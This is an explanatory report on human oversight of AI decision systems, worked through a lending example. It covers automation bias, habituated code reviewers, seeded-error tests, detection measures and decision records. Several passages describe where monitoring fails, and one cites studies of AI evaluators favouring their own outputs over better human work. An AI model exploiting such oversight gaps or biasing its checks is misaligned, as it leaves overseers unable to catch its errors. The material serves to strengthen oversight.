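A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and shows the net effect of the two kinds of error. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI outperformed people. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. The AI systems tested are now several generations old, but the pattern fits the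 accuracy test given earlier.

A later paper, *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared software that looks for fractures with radiologists who could consult the software as they wished. In 1,143 cases, the software alone was right 94.1 per cent of the time and the radiologists 93.4 per cent. In the 144 cases where the two disagreed, the radiologists were right in 68 and wrong in 76, so their departures from the software slightly lowered accuracy. The radiologists missed more fractures but raised fewer false alarms, a trade-off some hospitals might prefer.

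Those 144 disagreements account for every recorded error by the software or the radiologist, so the study contains no case in which both were wrong. That would be remarkable if true, but the researchers probably treated agreement as proof of a correct reading.

Radiologists did much better at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network that used an AI tool to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes the network's study of 32,501 scans, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists disagreed with the tool on about 2 per cent of scans. Experts sided with the radiologist in 85.6 per cent of the disagreements where the tool had flagged a clot and 89.8 per cent of those where it had not. An earlier conference presentation reported that radiologists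 were right in 77 per cent of disagreements, according to *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey).

This is good evidence that people can agree with a tool almost all the time and still exercise judgement. It doesn't measure their catch rate, because the experts examined only the disagreements. If the tool missed a clot and the radiologist, who had seen its result, missed it too, the scan counted as an agreement. Automation bias produces this kind of error. To find these errors, the hospital would have to re-examine a sample of the scans on which the two agreed.

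### What changes with practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for longer, studying 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism read by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year, and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or stopped checking, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that the data fit both explanations. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same.

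The tool also recorded how often radiologists hovered over its alerts with the mouse. Those who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the flagged clots. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who hovered over 8 per cent of alerts and among those who hovered over 45 per cent. Apparently, those who hovered least were ignoring the tool and those who hovered most were checking it closely. A lender that judged its reviewers by override rate alone could not distinguish between these two behaviours.

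The same question arises in software development, where a programmer proposes a change to shared code and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, making 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Requests for corrections halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

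Yu and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations. The agents' changes did not get smaller. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents, since that should have affected experienced and new reviewers alike.

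Reviewers may have commented less because the code improved, though Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of declining effort. Suppliers updated all four of the main agents during the period, and reviewers may have learned to give them clearer instructions as they gained experience. Nobody measured the quality of the code. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes sat in a queue. The study gives managers a good reason to check whether reviewers still catch errors after six months, but it doesn't show that these reviewers caught fewer errors.

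### Why an explanation can weaken the check

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps reviewers to have the model explain its recommendation. They ran the study at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, and had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Each person worked under two of three randomly assigned conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

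Screeners followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject proposals on subjective grounds 12 percentage points more often when the recommendations came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective, which screeners could check against the proposal. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it.

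Following a recommendation more often helps only if the recommendation is right. A later version of the study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covered 3,002 decisions. It found that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening with or without a rationale, but that adding the rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported on a newer version in which only the recommendation without a rationale improved decisions. With a rationale, screeners rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that the rationale suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation.

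The versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI at all, but in each of them explanations increased compliance without improving decisions. A decision counted as right if the screener agreed with a panel of experts, since nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. The finding has some support from medicine. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

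A language model generates its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation, by producing plausible text. The rationale is not a record of how the model reached its answer, so a convincing one is weak evidence that the answer is correct. It can still help a loan reviewer if it cites something she can check, such as "The bank statements show $3,100 a month against a stated $4,300", rather than a general judgement such as "The application lacks financial credibility".

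### Judging first, and seeing evidence instead of a verdict

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this among several designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a lender that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer may get one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

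Radiologists in the German breast-screening study judged first and saw the safety-net alert only after they had assessed an examination as clear. When the alert appeared, they kept their original assessment in just over half of cases, so they did not simply give in to it. Eisemann and colleagues reported that 541 of the women whose assessment the radiologists changed returned for further tests.

Judging first takes time. If it adds two minutes to a 12-minute review, the lender's ten reviewers can complete 257 reviews a day instead of 300. A reviewer may also become attached to her first answer and defend it by rejecting a correct recommendation. The EDPS suggests the method for non-urgent decisions. A lender might use it for recommended declines, or for a random sample of cases, which would at least show how often the recommendation changes reviewers' minds.

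Another option is to give reviewers evidence without a verdict. The screen could put an applicant's stated income beside the matching bank entries and leave the reviewer to decide what the difference means. Vasconcelos, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, says people engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself. In one earlier experiment, checking the AI's explanation of a text took as much work as reading the text, and people accepted the AI's answer without doing either. Comparing two figures is much easier than reading the whole loan file.

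However, software that selects the evidence can still steer the reviewer, who may never learn what it left out. Evidence can also draw her attention to the wrong thing. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than others. Hiding the verdict also gives up the benefit that the MIT Solve screeners got from a recommendation without an explanation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the researchers proposed testing a possible compromise, which is to show reasons on both sides.

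### Making agreement as demanding as disagreement

Like the hurried patent examiners, reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI when agreeing takes one click and overriding it requires an explanation. Even the EDPS's advice on training mentions an explanation only for rejected outputs. Managers can add to the pressure to agree. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

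The lender could require reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the model. To agree, a reviewer might have to name one fact in the file that supports the decision and does not appear in the model's summary, which she can do only by opening the file. But busy people learn to satisfy such a rule with stock phrases, or get a language model to write the reason for them. At one minute a case, writing 300 reasons would also take five hours a day, enough time for 25 reviews. Support for this rule comes more from reasoning about effort than from trials, so the lender should try it with a few reviewers first.

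### Second readers and rotation

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but may not reduce the total number of wrong decisions if either reviewer can override the model alone. Suppose two of the lender's reviewers independently examine each of the 300 applications under that rule, with the same catch rate and the same rate of wrong overrides. Together they miss about two of the 28 errors instead of the seven that one reviewer would miss, but they also wrongly overturn about 11 correct recommendations instead of five. The lender pays for twice as much reviewing and ends up with about as many wrong decisions as with one reviewer.

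The lender does better if a senior underwriter settles the roughly 21 cases a day on which the two readers disagree. If the underwriter always decided correctly, the lender would make about 14 wrong decisions a day instead of 24. At $2,000 an error, that would save $20,000 a day, while the extra reading costs $4,500 plus the underwriter's time.

These figures are a best case because they assume that the readers' mistakes are unrelated. Two people who have both read "Decline: unstable income" may well overlook the same letter, and if they miss exactly the same errors, the second reader catches nothing that the first missed. The EDPS describes a parallel arrangement, in which neither person knows the other's decision, and a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first's decision. Parallel reading keeps the two judgements more independent. Sequential reading suits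 decisions that allow time for reflection, but the second reader may be inclined to agree with the first reader as well as with the model.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that no one person reviews too large a share of the AI's work, and rechecking long runs of approvals. Rotation makes sense if repetition makes reviewers careless. But reviewers may instead agree with the AI more often because they have learned where it is reliable. In that case, rotation could replace them with less experienced people, and in Dratsch's study the inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. The lender could instead vary each reviewer's tasks during the working day by including some applications without an AI recommendation, which would break the routine while keeping experienced people on the work.

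All these measures depend on limiting reviewers' workload, because a reviewer with 3.6 minutes per case has no time to form their own judgement first or write a useful reason.

### Paying for careful review

Rewards are hard to design because a reviewer who doesn't check is usually right anyway. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful review at $3, and the lender pays her a bonus for each error she catches. If one case in ten contains an error and she would catch 75 per cent of them, she gains from checking only if the bonus exceeds $40. If one case in 100 contains an error, the bonus has to exceed $400. Motivating people to oversee an AI may therefore cost more as the AI becomes more reliable, which is also the general conclusion of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

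The bonus also has to depend on the right measure. If the lender pays for overrides, it will get more of them, including wrong ones. Paying for speed may lead reviewers to skip proper checks. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. The EDPS reports that targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy and that many employees processed them without proper review.

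Paying reviewers for good financial results can also discourage them from checking the AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI system's default predictions. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. A lender that pays reviewers only for loans that perform well may therefore discourage them from finding out why the model rejects applicants.

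The fairest way to set a reviewer's bonus is to score their decisions on cases where the lender already knows the correct answer, including cases with deliberately planted errors, and to penalise them for overturning correct recommendations.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. A lender can use the checks in the second column to test its review design against them before reviewers start work.

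| Mistaken assumption | What the lender can check |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | How it treats applicants unlike those in its training data, such as people paid by the job |
| The system will hand over unusual cases | Which rules outside the model send such cases to a reviewer |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Whether reviewers decide differently when they can't see the recommendation |
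| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | How often, and in which cases, reviewers depart from the recommendation |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | What happened to the last reviewer whose override proved wrong |
| People and machines work better together | Whether reviewed decisions contain fewer errors than the model's own |
| Reviewers have the means to override | How many steps an override takes compared with an agreement |
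| Explanations improve oversight | Whether reviewers catch more errors with the explanation than without it |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Whether the board would still approve the model if reviewers caught half as many errors |
| Reviewers know what to do | Whether two reviewers follow the same procedure when a document looks forged |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Whether they catch as many errors in the last hour of the day as in the first |
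| Reviewers have suitable intentions | What their targets and bonuses reward |

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case in which it failed, which shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. The paper also cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool as well as a lack of independent judgement. Northwell's radiologists agreed with their tool even more often, and when they disagreed with it, experts usually sided with the radiologists.

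Lenders might give the last assumption too little attention. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these might catch a misread payslip but still approve a discriminatory refusal, because they don't regard the discrimination as an error.

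### AI that helps the reviewer

A second AI tool can catch slips that reviewers make. Northwell used language software to extract findings from radiologists' reports and compare them with the clot detector's output. Experts then examined the disagreements and corrected the reports where necessary. Carey reported conference figures for 3,137 scans that showed a clot. Only the AI identified the clot in 3 per cent of them (about 94 scans), and only the radiologist did in 12.5 per cent.

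A lender could use a similar tool to check whether income figures match across documents, whether a page is missing, or whether a reviewer's stated reason contradicts the file. A person can confirm the result of each check in seconds. It is safer to use the tool to flag possible problems than to mark cases as clear. In the German screening study, radiologists spent less time on examinations labelled "normal", though they still sent 8,032 of them for further assessment and so found the 20 cancers mentioned earlier.

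The second tool may also share the first model's errors. If both are given the same forged payslip, both may accept it as genuine. Language models from different companies may also have been trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and suppliers differed, so buying the second tool from another company helps less than it seems to.

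An AI checker may also favour work like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 tended to prefer its own news summaries to those written by people or other models. The research group Epoch AI tested several newer models on research tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that they preferred their own output to better human work. Neither study involved lending, so the results may not carry over. If they do, an AI checker that compares a reviewer's override with the model's recommendation could side with the model when the reviewer is right.

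The lender can reduce this risk by hiding the first model's recommendation from the checker and giving the checker information that the first model lacked, such as confirmation from the employer. It should also choose the checker by the share of the first model's known errors that it flags. A checker that judges 96 per cent of applications correctly will still catch none of the first model's 40 daily errors if it makes the same 40 itself.

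## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The lender can judge its human reviewers by the same measure, the share of known errors they catch. It may be tempted to use the override rate instead, because the software already records every override.

A manager can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether reviewers are catching errors. In the worked example, reviewers override about 26 of the 300 recommendations they see each day. If that number fell to ten, the model may have improved. With only six wrong recommendations out of 300, equally careful reviewers would correct four or five of them and overturn about six correct ones. But the model may also still be making 28 errors, while tired reviewers catch seven and overturn three correct recommendations. A steady number isn't reassuring either, because reviewers who overrode 26 recommendations at random would correct about two errors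 and introduce about 24 new ones.

A checklist has a similar weakness, because a team could pass it without catching a single error. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with empirical tests as ways of checking oversight under the EU AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that reviewers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Testing takes expertise that a small lender may not have, and the results may not apply in other settings. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. Their position paper reports no experiment, but they rightly warn that without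 concrete standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

### Separating ability from willingness

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because she can't see that it is wrong, or because she has doubts but lets it through. More training might help in the first case but do nothing in the second. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish the two with signal detection theory, a standard psychological method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. *Sensitivity* is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and *response bias* is her readiness to intervene.

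Each application leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more of it than right ones, but the two overlap, since an honest applicant can have odd bank statements and a forged payslip can look perfect. If each group forms a bell curve, sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A reviewer with a *d*′ of zero is guessing. She overrides when her suspicion passes a certain level, and the *criterion*, written *c*, is the distance of that level from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive *c* means that she leans towards accepting recommendations. (It has nothing to do with the catch rate or the review cost, which the same letter stood for earlier.)

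The lender can calculate both from two percentages, the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrong-override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(wrong-override rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes −2.05.

Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to examine how an AI tool's design changes people's decision thresholds. If a lender redesigns its review screen and the catch rate rises, it should check whether *d*′ rose too, because reviewers may just have become more willing to override everything.

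### Planting errors with known answers

To measure the catch rate, the lender can plant *seeded errors*, which are cases with a known wrong recommendation, among the ordinary applications.

Airports have long run similar tests on baggage screeners. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional images of guns and other threats at random throughout their shifts and records their responses. Officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent. Airports need these tests because real weapons are so rare that a screener's ordinary work reveals almost nothing about whether she would notice one.

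Suppose the lender plants 40 errors in a month, about two each working day, among roughly 6,300 reviews. Reviewing the 40 cases takes eight hours of staff time. The reviewers catch 26 of the errors, or 65 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to 78 per cent. The 75 per cent assumed earlier is still possible, but 65 per cent is now the better estimate.

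At that rate, reviewers miss about ten of each day's 28 errors instead of seven, and the lender makes 27 wrong decisions a day instead of 24. At the bottom of the interval it would make about 31, still fewer than the model's 40, so the review is worth keeping. But each review prevents less harm than the lender thought, which raises the routing threshold from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent.

A senior underwriter's recheck of the overrides shows that reviewers overturn 2 per cent of correct recommendations. The formulas then give a *d*′ of about 2.4 and a *c* of about 0.8. The reviewers distinguish right from wrong recommendations fairly well, and they lean towards accepting them.

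Telling the reviewers to override more often would probably be a mistake. With the same *d*′ and no bias towards accepting or overriding, they would catch 89 per cent of errors but also overturn 11 per cent of correct recommendations, about 30 a day. The lender would then make 45 wrong decisions, more than if it had no reviewers. Over 90 per cent of the recommendations they see are correct, so reviewers should need convincing before they override one. If a missed error and a wrong override cost the same, the best *c* for this queue is about 0.9, close to where the reviewers already are. If a missed error costs three times as much, the best *c* is about 0.5, and their manager should encourage them to act on weaker doubts.

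This manager should therefore focus on raising *d*′, for example by showing reviewers the bank entries behind a stated income. If *d*′ rose to 3 and the rate of wrong overrides stayed at 2 per cent, reviewers would catch about 83 per cent of errors.

| Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | *d*′ | *c* | What the manager should try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.8 | Better evidence or more time per case |
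| 40% | 0.1% | 2.8 | 1.7 | Make overriding easier, and stop penalising it |
| 65% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 | Train reviewers on the cases they wrongly overturn |
| 10% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.7 | Find out whether reviewers open the files at all, and cut the caseload |

The first and third teams have the same catch rate, but the third does far more damage to correct decisions. These figures are approximate. Suspicion may not follow bell curves, and with only 40 seeded errors, the lender's true *d*′ could be from about 2.1 to 2.8.

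The lender also has to decide what counts as catching an error. Langer and colleagues hold that for oversight to be effective, reviewers must reliably detect errors and intervene effectively. Gaube and colleagues add that detection depends partly on how easy the errors are to spot. A reviewer who writes "income looks high" and then approves the loan has noticed the error without correcting it. The lender should score that as a miss but keep the note, because it suggests that the reviewer needed more authority or an easier way to object.

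### Blind second review

The lender can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. To find others, it can have a senior underwriter re-examine a random sample of real applications without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because either could sway her judgement.

Most of the sample should come from cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, the kind Northwell's experts did not re-examine. If the lender's reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, they agree with about 276 recommendations a day, of which about ten are wrong. A monthly sample of 200 agreed cases would contain about seven errors. The lender can re-estimate the catch rate from these seven and the 18 errors a day that reviewers correct, as measured by the override checks. The estimate would still be 65 per cent, with an interval of roughly 48 to 79 per cent.

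Blind review is thus about as precise as the seeded test, but at half an hour a case it takes 100 hours of a senior underwriter's time. The seeded test takes eight hours of reviewing, plus the time to prepare the errors. The advantage of blind review is that the lender learns about errors that really occur. If the two estimates differ widely, the seeded errors are probably easier or harder to catch than the real ones.

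The second underwriter can also be wrong, so a third person should settle disagreements without knowing who made which decision. The lender should also occasionally give the same application to two senior underwriters. If they disagree on one case in ten, many of the "errors" in the sample may be matters of judgement. A separate sample of straight-through approvals would test the model and the routing rule, not the reviewers.

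### Checking overrides and long runs of approvals

In its June 2026 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) advised firms to track overrides, analyse their patterns and use what they learn to improve both the AI system and the oversight. The lender can start by checking how its overrides turned out. When a reviewer approves an applicant whom the model wanted to decline, the lender eventually sees whether the borrower repays. Sound loans sometimes default, so the lender should judge these approvals by comparing the default rate across a few hundred of them with the rate it would accept. When a reviewer declines someone the model wanted to approve, there is no repayment record, so a senior underwriter has to judge the file.

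If the test results are right, reviewers make about 24 overrides a day, and 18 of them are correct. If the audit found that only half were correct, reviewers would be objecting to the wrong cases, and the lender could look for a shared cause, such as a misleading highlight on the screen. Reviewers should see the results too, or they may repeat the same mistake for years.

For AI agents, the FSB also suggested investigating cases in which people consistently approve recommendations without changing them, or override them so often that the agent seems badly misaligned with its task. The same advice suits a loan queue, provided the lender knows how long a run of agreements with the AI has to be before it is suspicious. Each of the lender's ten reviewers handles about 30 cases a day and overrides about 8 per cent of them. If cases arrive in random order, the team will produce about three runs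 of 60 or more agreements a month by chance. A run of 90 or more, which takes a reviewer at least three days, should occur by chance only about once in four months.

The lender could therefore audit any run of 90. A senior underwriter would re-examine a sample of the cases blind and check whether the reviewer had opened the documents. The run may have an innocent explanation, such as a batch of easy applications, so the lender should not treat the run itself as evidence of carelessness.

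### How the tests go wrong

Reviewers may recognise the seeded errors. A fictional applicant with round-number wages and no address history will make them suspicious for the wrong reason, and the test will overstate how often they catch real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger describe the same problem in airport screening. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, they warn that some of the threats projected into X-ray images look artificial, which may make the system less effective. The lender can build its cases from real past mistakes with the personal details changed, send them through the normal intake process, and retire each one after use. Before relying on the cases, it can ask a few underwriters to pick them out of a mixed pile. If the underwriters do better than chance, the cases need to be made more realistic.

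Seeded errors can also be realistic but unrepresentative. If most of them are arithmetic slips, a good result shows little about forged documents. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats that represent the items screeners have to find, and taking account of how difficult each image is. The lender should likewise seed a large, representative set of errors, take account of how difficult each one is to spot, and spread the cases across the working day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer projected threats after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. Loan reviewers do a different job, so the ten-minute figure won't apply to them, but a test held only in the first hour of the day could still overstate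 what they catch at five o'clock.

Unfair decisions are especially hard to plant as test cases. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once, so there may be no agreed right answer to check reviewers against. The board would first have to decide what counts as unfair. The lender could then plant pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex, with a wrong refusal in each, and compare how often reviewers correct the refusals of men and of women.

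When a test has few seeded errors, managers may react to chance variation. If the lender's reviewers caught 20 of 40 the next month instead of 26, the fall could easily be due to chance. At the same catch rate, pooling four months' results gives 160 cases and narrows the interval to about 57 to 72 per cent. The accountable owner should also decide in advance which result would lead to shorter queues or a new screen, so that nobody explains away a bad one. A bigger one-off test is needed after a large change to the model, the screen or the team, because pooling results from before and after the change would hide its effect.

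Targets can also make the override rate a less reliable measure. If the lender demanded a rate of 10 per cent, reviewers would have to override about six more cases a day. If they picked these at random from the cases they would otherwise have accepted, they would correct about one more error a week but create nearly six new ones a day. The lender should therefore set no target for overrides. The FSB recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions instead.

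If the lender planted a wrong refusal in a real person's application and the reviewer missed it, that person could lose a home. The lender should therefore use only fictional applicants or altered copies of closed files. The contact details in both must be fictional, because a conscientious reviewer may phone the employer. Each planted case needs a marker that reviewers can't see and that stops the system from sending letters, paying out money or reporting to credit agencies. A named person should check every evening that all of that day's planted cases have been removed from the queue and from the data engineers use to retrain the model.

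Finally, the tests can turn into surveillance of staff. With 40 seeded errors a month and ten reviewers, each reviewer sees about four. One who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent, so a monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect luck. Even after a year and 48 cases, the range for each reviewer would be about as wide as the whole team's after one month. The lender should tell reviewers before it starts that it plants cases, what it records and who can see the results. It should report results for the team, use individual results for coaching, and base bonuses or discipline on them only when a long record and a blind review of real cases agree. The team's results should go to the accountable owner first, because a low catch rate may result from the caseload the owner set.

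## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

The lender learns from seeded errors how well its reviewers perform as a team, but it can't account for an individual refusal unless it kept a *decision record*, the stored evidence of what the model recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, and who answers for the process. With a good record, somebody who had no part in the decision can establish these facts months later, including what the reviewer could have done about the recommendation and who the accountable owner was that day.

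In June 2026, contributors to a European Commission forum discussed this test under the title *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*. Thokozile Phiri, who started the discussion, gave the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri wrote that many organisations could show six months later that an override took place, but far fewer could show the model version, the confidence score and the other information the clinician had. Royce Priem replied that two of the facts, what the clinician saw and whether she could still intervene, are lost unless a system captures them at the moment of decision. These are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri went on to promote a record-keeping framework. But Priem's distinction is sound, because a hospital that has redesigned a screen can't look up what it used to show, even if it can look up which model it was running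 at the time.

### One complete record

Suppose the lender's model recommends declining a $12,000 loan and a reviewer agrees. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213. Recommendation at 10:16 on 9 March 2026, review from 14:06 to 14:18 |
| Model and prompt version | Credit model 4.2, both requested and used. Income comparison by a language model, version of 12 January, prompt 17 |
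| Input data | Stated income $4,300 a month, income found $3,100, existing loan repayments $900. Links to the credit file and five documents |
| Recommendation and confidence | Decline. Calibrated chance of error 9 per cent. Would change to "approve" at an income of $3,600, all else equal |
| Evidence displayed | Stated income beside the wages paid into one bank account. A payslip from a second employer appeared only in a list of other documents |
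| Time spent | 11 minutes 40 seconds with the file open. Reviewer opened four of the five documents |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | J. Marsh: decline. "Wages come to $3,100, not $4,300. Nothing on file explains the difference." |
| Authority to intervene | Could approve, ask for documents or refer the case, without a manager's consent. Refusal letter not yet sent |
| Accountable owner | A. Silva, head of lending |

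The version field needs care because a language model's general name can point to a newer version from one month to the next. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, therefore use separate fields for the model an organisation requested and the model that ran. They work for the software company JFrog and designed their format for AI agents that write code. The format requires an entry for the accountable owner but makes the entry for human reviewers optional. A lender should require both, since the owner and the reviewer are responsible for different things.

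The entry about the refusal letter matters because it shows whether the reviewer could still have prevented the refusal. If the lender's software had sent the letter at 14:00, she would have opened the case six minutes too late, and the record of her "decision" would be misleading.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers between people and software. It proposes that organisations also record when authority passes between a person and the software, when a person checks the work, and who owns the final decision. The paper uses an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case to show what such a log would contain, but it does not show whether a company could afford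 to keep one.

### How the record supports an appeal

Six weeks later, the applicant appeals. She explains that a second employer pays her $1,200 a month into another account, which makes up the whole difference. The lender gives the appeal to a senior underwriter who had no part in the refusal.

The underwriter can see from the record that the payslip was on file in March, that the income comparison left it out, and that the reviewer didn't open it. She confirms the second job with the employer and reruns model 4.2 with an income of $4,300. The model recommends approval, and she approves the loan. If the lender had stored only "Declined, confirmed by reviewer", she would probably have seen the same comparison and might well have upheld the refusal.

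The record also helps the lender judge the reviewer fairly. She had enough time and could have asked for more documents, but she did not open the page that explained the difference, and wrote that nothing explained it. But the screen, which is the accountable owner's responsibility, had steered her away from that page.

### Case records, oversight descriptions and change logs

To find out why the comparison left out the second job, the underwriter needs the *change log*, where the lender records each change to its models, prompts, thresholds and screens. On 2 March an engineer replaced prompt 16 with prompt 17 to make the comparison shorter, and the language model began to read only the account with the largest wage payments. By the time of the appeal, the model had recommended declining about 7,000 applications with the new prompt. The lender can search the records of those cases for unopened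 payslips and contact the applicants, most of whom will not have appealed.

Each entry in the change log should give the old and new settings, the reason, the test results, the time the change took effect and the person who approved it. The lender should record changes to its own rules as carefully as changes to the model. If it raises the routing threshold from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent after a seeded-error test, some approvals that would previously have gone to a reviewer will take effect without review. The lender can also use the log to trace drift.

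A third document describes the oversight arrangement, for which Gaube and colleagues provide a template. An organisation first describes the task: its goals and risks, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the rules they work under. It then describes the oversight, including its purpose, the tools, the overseers' skills and authority, and the reporting lines. Finally, it sets out how, and how often, the overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. It describes real-time, systemic and compliance oversight separately.

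Their hiring example shows how this can expose a situation in which two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. An AI system scores applicants' recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. It transcribes poor-quality audio badly, and even worse when English is not the applicant's first language, which can lower the score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness.

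Gaube and colleagues don't identify the two overseers, but the completed template suggests how it could happen. Under the template, both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system, and all the overseers must use their own discretion. If scores fell for people with a foreign accent, the technician could wait for a ruling on fairness while the compliance officer waited for a technical report. A lender can avoid this by writing down who must stop the model and at what error rate.

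Another weakness of the hiring example is that its overseers document their work by reporting problems to one another, so nobody can later distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never happened. In the same paper's air-traffic example, the control systems log every action controllers take and their conversations with pilots, and investigators can replay an incident. Most lenders don't need that much detail, but they do need to record reviews that end in agreement.

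### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires much less than the record above. Under Article 12 of the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

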